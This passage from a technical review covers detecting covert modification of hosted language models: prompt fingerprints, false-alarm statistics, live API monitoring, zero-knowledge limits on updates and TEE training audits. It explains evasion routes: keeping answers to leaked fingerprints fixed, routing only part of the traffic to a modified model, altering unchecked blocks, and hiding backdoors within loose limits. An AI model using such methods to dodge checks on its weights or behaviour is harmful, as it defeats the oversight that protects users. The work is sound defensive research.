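| LoRA | 37.88% | 10 | 14.2% |

A tester who calibrated on full fine-tuning would send three prompts, which would detect only 76% of the LoRA modifications. Sending ten prompts would fix this low detection rate but would also flag about one honest host in seven.

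These numbers don't apply to other models. On Mistral 7B, where RESF detects LoRA 32.01% of the time, a tester would need 12 prompts. But RESF's false positive rate on that model is only 0.24%, so 12 prompts would flag 2.8% of honest hosts. The hardest scope to detect can also differ, since ESF detected last-layers fine-tuning less often than LoRA on some models.

Defenders should fine-tune their own copies of the model they want to protect, using all three scopes and several learning rates. They can then base the number of prompts on the scope whose changes their test detects least often. They should also check that each copy has learned some new behaviour.

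### Reducing false alarms

Requiring more than one alarm reduces false positives much faster than it reduces detection. The table gives three rules that each detect at least 99% of LoRA modifications at the rates for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, again assuming independent prompts. RESF sends each prompt up to 100 times.

| Rule | LoRA detected | Unmodified models flagged | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, at least one alarm | 99.1% | 14.2% | 1,000 |
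| 15 prompts, at least two alarms | 99.2% | 2.1% | 1,500 |
| 19 prompts, at least three alarms | 99.1% | 0.3% | 1,900 |

The difference matters most when tampering is rare. If 10 of 1,000 hosts ran a LoRA-modified model, the one-alarm rule would flag nearly all 10, but also about 140 honest hosts. Only 7% of the flagged hosts would be running a modified model. The three-alarm rule would flag about three honest hosts, which raises that share to 78%.

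Real prompts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of all LoRA modifications trigger an alarm on 60% of prompts and the other half on only 16%. The average is still 38%, but ten prompts would detect 91% of modifications instead of 99%, and reaching 99% would take 23 prompts. The average rate for a single prompt doesn't show how much detection varies between modifications, but defenders can measure this by testing many modified copies and recording how many prompts detect each one.

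False alarms can also occur together. If a host changes its sampling temperature or hardware, many prompts may trigger false alarms at once, so requiring three alarms would give little protection.

Repeated testing makes false accusations more likely. At a 14.2% false positive rate, a daily test would flag an honest host about once a week. Even the three-alarm rule would have about an 8% chance of producing a false accusation within 30 days. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% over a year of daily tests would require a false positive rate of about 0.014% per test. A less demanding option is to retest with new prompts after an alarm. Two independent ten-prompt tests would both flag an honest host 2% of the time and a LoRA-modified one 98% of the time.

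### Ruling out harmless causes

Even a statistically solid alarm may have a cause other than fine-tuning. Temperature is the easiest to check. At RESF's false positive rates, testing with ten prompts under the one-alarm rule would flag 19% of unmodified models at a temperature of 1.0, but only 0.3% at 0.1. Testers should set the temperature themselves when the host allows it.

Quantization is harder to handle because RESF detects 4-bit quantization more often than LoRA fine-tuning. A host that openly serves a 4-bit version would therefore cause more alarms than one that secretly serves a LoRA backdoor. The owner can avoid this by making separate fingerprints for each approved version, but neither the RESF nor the ESF experiments test how well such fingerprints detect fine-tuning on top of quantization.

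Differences in hardware, software version and server load also shift the probabilities slightly. The best control is an unmodified copy that the defender runs on several common setups. If the test flags that copy on one setup, an alarm from a host with the same setup is weak evidence that the weights were modified.

Some harmful changes don't involve the weights. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. They also describe infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

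Faults like that are hard to detect because most answers come from a model that works correctly. A host that sent only some of its traffic to a modified model would be hard to detect for the same reason. If 16% of answers come from the modified model, each token's frequency shifts by only 16% as much, and a test that compares frequencies needs about 39 times as many answers. An ESF prompt that would normally detect 70% of LoRA modifications with one query would detect about 11%. Spreading queries over different times and accounts makes it more likely that some reach the modified model.

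### What live monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints from 10 providers. Over more than four months, they queried each endpoint hourly while they tracked it and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so there were at most 35 separate events.

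Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year and Lambda 1.9, whereas OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, although users might expect them to be more stable because their weights are published.

These results don't show how common fine-tuning is, because the method doesn't identify the cause of a change. In one case on the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

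The live system was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, it compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the test statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means the tokens' log probabilities moved by 1 on average, and a move of 1 multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. In the earlier three-token example, raising one logit by 0.1 gave a value of only 0.042. A light LoRA fine-tune could easily stay below the live threshold.

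B3IT, the border-input method, needs only a model's text output. Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Only one change is directly confirmed, by Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different 14-billion-weight model on January 29. Two of the other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324, may relate to a similar replacement. The confirmed case is a whole-model swap, which is much easier to detect than a small update.

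Both systems compare a host with its own past, so neither can detect a modification that the host made before monitoring began. For an open-weight model, the defender can compare the first reading with a trusted copy. Comparing several hosts of the same model is less reliable. If a prompt is a border input on one host, its odds of being one on another host of the same model are only 2.4 times as high as otherwise, so many border inputs aren't shared between hosts.

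Monitoring is cheap. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $2.20 with B3IT. The average for the endpoints in the B3IT experiment, many of them cheaper models, would be $0.52. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using such a system to trigger more thorough tests. That is sensible, but defenders worried about LoRA should also run the thorough tests on a schedule, because the cheap ones may never detect a LoRA change.

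### Keeping fingerprints secret

A host that learns which prompts a tester uses can try to preserve its old answers to those prompts while changing others. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their fingerprints into two halves and giving one half to a simulated attacker. As the attacker trained, the detection rate for a single leaked fingerprint fell to zero, while the rate for an unleaked one fell only slightly. They describe the setup inconsistently, as clean fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, an image dataset, in the text and as a backdoor in Qwen-2.5-0.5B in the figure caption. The general result is still plausible, since training a model to keep some answers fixed doesn't necessarily preserve its answers to unrelated prompts.

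The third party that stores the fingerprints could hand out each one only once, but a large supply takes some work to make. Hu and colleagues needed about eight hours on two GPUs to generate 100 prompts for a 7-billion-weight model, so a daily test with ten new prompts would take about 290 hours a year on the same hardware. Border inputs are much cheaper to replace. The initial search and reference samples cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

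Optimized prompts also tend to look strange, which makes them easy to filter. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 20 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary 20-token texts from Alpaca have a perplexity of about 20, compared with about 5,700 for RESF's prompts and about 5.6 million for ESF's.

Both teams found ways to make the prompts look more natural:

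- Hu and colleagues spread the 20 optimized tokens through 100 tokens of ordinary text, which lowered the perplexity to 32.
- Bai and colleagues added a term to the optimization that keeps the prompt close to its original meaning. This lowered the perplexity to 66, but the detection rate was only 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five.
- Bai and colleagues also tried embedding the tokens in longer text, which gave a perplexity of 43 and, they say, comparably high detection rates.

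More natural prompts can be less sensitive, so defenders should calibrate on the prompts they will actually send. Log-probability tracking has less of this problem because ordinary prompts work almost as well as any other. Its AUC differed by only about one percentage point across 16 prompts with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens, so a tester can vary the prompt instead of always sending "x".

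### Proofs that limit an update

Sometimes a host has permission to fine-tune a model but wants to keep the new weights secret. For this case, Shang and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner of the reference model and the host each publish a commitment, a code that binds them to specific weights without disclosing those weights. The host then proves that the update stays within an agreed limit on its norm, its rank or the number of weights it changes.

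The rank proof suits LoRA. It treats each matrix as a polynomial in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is multiplied by XⁱYʲ, counting from zero. In the earlier example of a rank-1 update, the rows were (2, 1, 1), (4, 2, 2) and (6, 3, 3). Its polynomial is the product of two simpler ones:

(1 + 2X + 3X²)(2 + Y + Y²)

The fine-tuner commits to both factors before the checker picks random values for X and Y. At X = 2 and Y = 3, the factors are 17 and 14, so the update's polynomial must equal their product, 238. If the fine-tuner had also raised the last entry of the matrix from 3 to 4, the polynomial would equal 274 and the check would fail. A rank-8 update is a sum of eight such products. Shang and colleagues use numbers so large that a false claim about a 4096 by 4096 matrix passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

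An honest host that merged its LoRA update and stored the result in bf16 would usually fail the rank check because of rounding. To pass, it would need to keep the adapter separate or store the merged weights precisely enough to preserve the update's rank.

Full fine-tuning has no rank limit to prove, so its proof has to rely on the norm, which measures the overall size of the update. The fine-tuner multiplies each weight change by +1 or −1 at random, adds up the results and shows that the total is below a threshold. It repeats this check 40 times. At Shang and colleagues' settings, the threshold is 4.4 times the permitted update size, which is too loose. If an update is 1.5 times the permitted size and spread evenly over many weights, the 40 checks should catch it only about 13% of the time, but Shang and colleagues report catching 498 out of 500.

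Their theorem also fails at these settings. It implies that an accepted update is almost certainly at most about 1.35 times the permitted size. But if an update changes only one weight, every total has the same size as the change, so an update four times the permitted size would always pass. A simple repair would be to check the average of the squared totals, because that average has an expected value of exactly the squared update size.

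Verifying a model with only its last layers fine-tuned would require two kinds of proof. A rank limit of zero would show that the frozen layers are unchanged, while the trained layers would need a norm limit. Shang and colleagues don't test this case.

### Can a short proof cover any kind of update?

Shang and colleagues argue that short proofs are possible only because these updates have some structure. They claim that if a policy let a fixed fraction of the weights change in any way, a proof of compliance would have to grow in proportion to the size of the model. If a shorter proof were enough, they reason, someone with the old weights could send a short message that let someone with the new weights tell whether few or many had changed. They cite an older result in communication theory that no short message can do this.

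The argument has a gap, because it only requires the message to distinguish some number of changed weights from three times that number. If these are 10% and 30% of the model, a random sample of 200 weights is enough to tell them apart, since about 20 of them would have changed in one case and about 60 in the other. A version with a narrower margin might hold, but it would need a different proof.

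The claim also covers only proofs that remain secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Under ordinary cryptographic assumptions, general-purpose proofs can be very short. The one that Shang and colleagues use as a baseline proves a norm limit in 192 bytes, but the host would need about 11 hours to make the proof for one 4096 by 4096 matrix, compared with 19 seconds for their own norm proof.

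For a matrix of that size, a rank-8 proof takes 2.2 KB and a norm proof takes 67 KB, so a narrow scope gives the checker a smaller proof. It also gives a more exact guarantee, but it doesn't save the host any work, since the rank proof takes 29 seconds to make.

For a whole GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the proofs took 6.2 minutes to make and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and totaled 1.7 MB. At the same speeds, the simplified 32-layer model from earlier would take about 2.4 hours on one processor core. These figures are optimistic because the prototype simulates part of the cryptography.

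The GPT-2 test also shows how a loose limit can hide a change. LoRA should have left the feed-forward matrices unchanged, but Shang and colleagues report that layers without LoRA changed by 0.3 to 2.9. These layers passed because the limit was 3.0. A limit of zero would have revealed the change.

Even a perfect proof would not show whether the update is harmful. For example, the backdoored LoRA models from BackdoorLLM would satisfy a rank-8 limit. Shang and colleagues recommend combining their proofs with behavioural tests. The proofs also apply only to the weights that the host committed to, so users need further evidence that those weights produced the answers they receive.

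### Auditing the training run

A customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model may want to check that the provider used the agreed data and settings. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system for checking this. AFTune relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

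AFTune divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. The provider trains at nearly full speed on ordinary hardware, storing the values that pass between blocks and sending their hashes to the customer. Later, the customer chooses some blocks, and the TEE repeats their calculations and compares the results. The hashes of the original model and the customer's data fix the starting point of the run. The customer should choose the blocks only after receiving all the hashes, so that the provider can't predict which ones it must compute correctly.

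The figures in the table are for Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 training examples, with four layers and eight steps per block. The LoRA run used rank 64 on the query and value matrices.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training time | 62.8 s | 45.1 s |
| Training time with AFTune | 76.1 s (+21%) | 52.5 s (+16%) |
| Stored evidence | 146 GB | 115 GB |
| Time to check one block | 48.2 s | 34.2 s |

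Auditing LoRA takes fewer resources than auditing full fine-tuning, but the difference is modest because the values that pass between layers take up just as much space. These figures are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common optimizer, full fine-tuning had 33% overhead and needed 207 GB.

The run has 128 blocks, so checking them all one after another would take about 1 hour 43 minutes for full fine-tuning and 1 hour 13 minutes for LoRA. Customers can check several at once or check only a random sample. Sampling works well when misconduct affects many blocks. For example, if the provider skips half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks detects this 99.3% of the time.

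Sampling is much less likely to catch narrow tampering. If the provider alters 10% of the weights at a single step, only one block may be wrong, and checking half of the blocks gives a 50% chance of finding it. A one-off change to the last three layers would be about as narrow. If the provider instead secretly trained those layers throughout the run, 16 blocks would be wrong, and checking 30% of all blocks would detect the tampering more than 99% of the time.

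AFTune needs a lot of cooperation from the provider, which has to publish a hash of the base model in advance, store the evidence and run the TEEs. The audit shows that the provider followed the agreed recipe but doesn't check whether that recipe was safe. Because the customer supplies the training data, a customer who deliberately trains a backdoor into a model would still pass.

### Checking that the answers came from the approved weights

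Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but they are far too slow for normal use. Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take about 25 hours. TOPLOC uses a special kind of hash instead of a full proof. Chauvin and colleagues describe it as much more efficient, but it still needs the provider's cooperation.

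AFTune can check a model's answers in the same way it checks training. The provider records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) recomputes a block that the customer selects. For Llama-3.1-8B with four layers per block, this added 4% to the response time and 0.84 MB of storage per request, and each check took 12.5 seconds. But the provider has to run the model in 32-bit precision. Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors in bf16 are large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's internal values.

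Last-layers fine-tuning is the hardest scope to detect with this kind of check. Full fine-tuning, or LoRA on every attention matrix, changes all eight blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, so any block could reveal the change. Fine-tuning the last three layers changes only the final block. A customer who checks one random block per request has a one-in-eight chance of selecting that block each time, and would need 35 requests for a 99% chance of selecting it at least once. At 12.5 seconds each, that takes about seven minutes. Always checking the final block would catch this modification on the first request, but a provider that knew this could change an earlier block instead.
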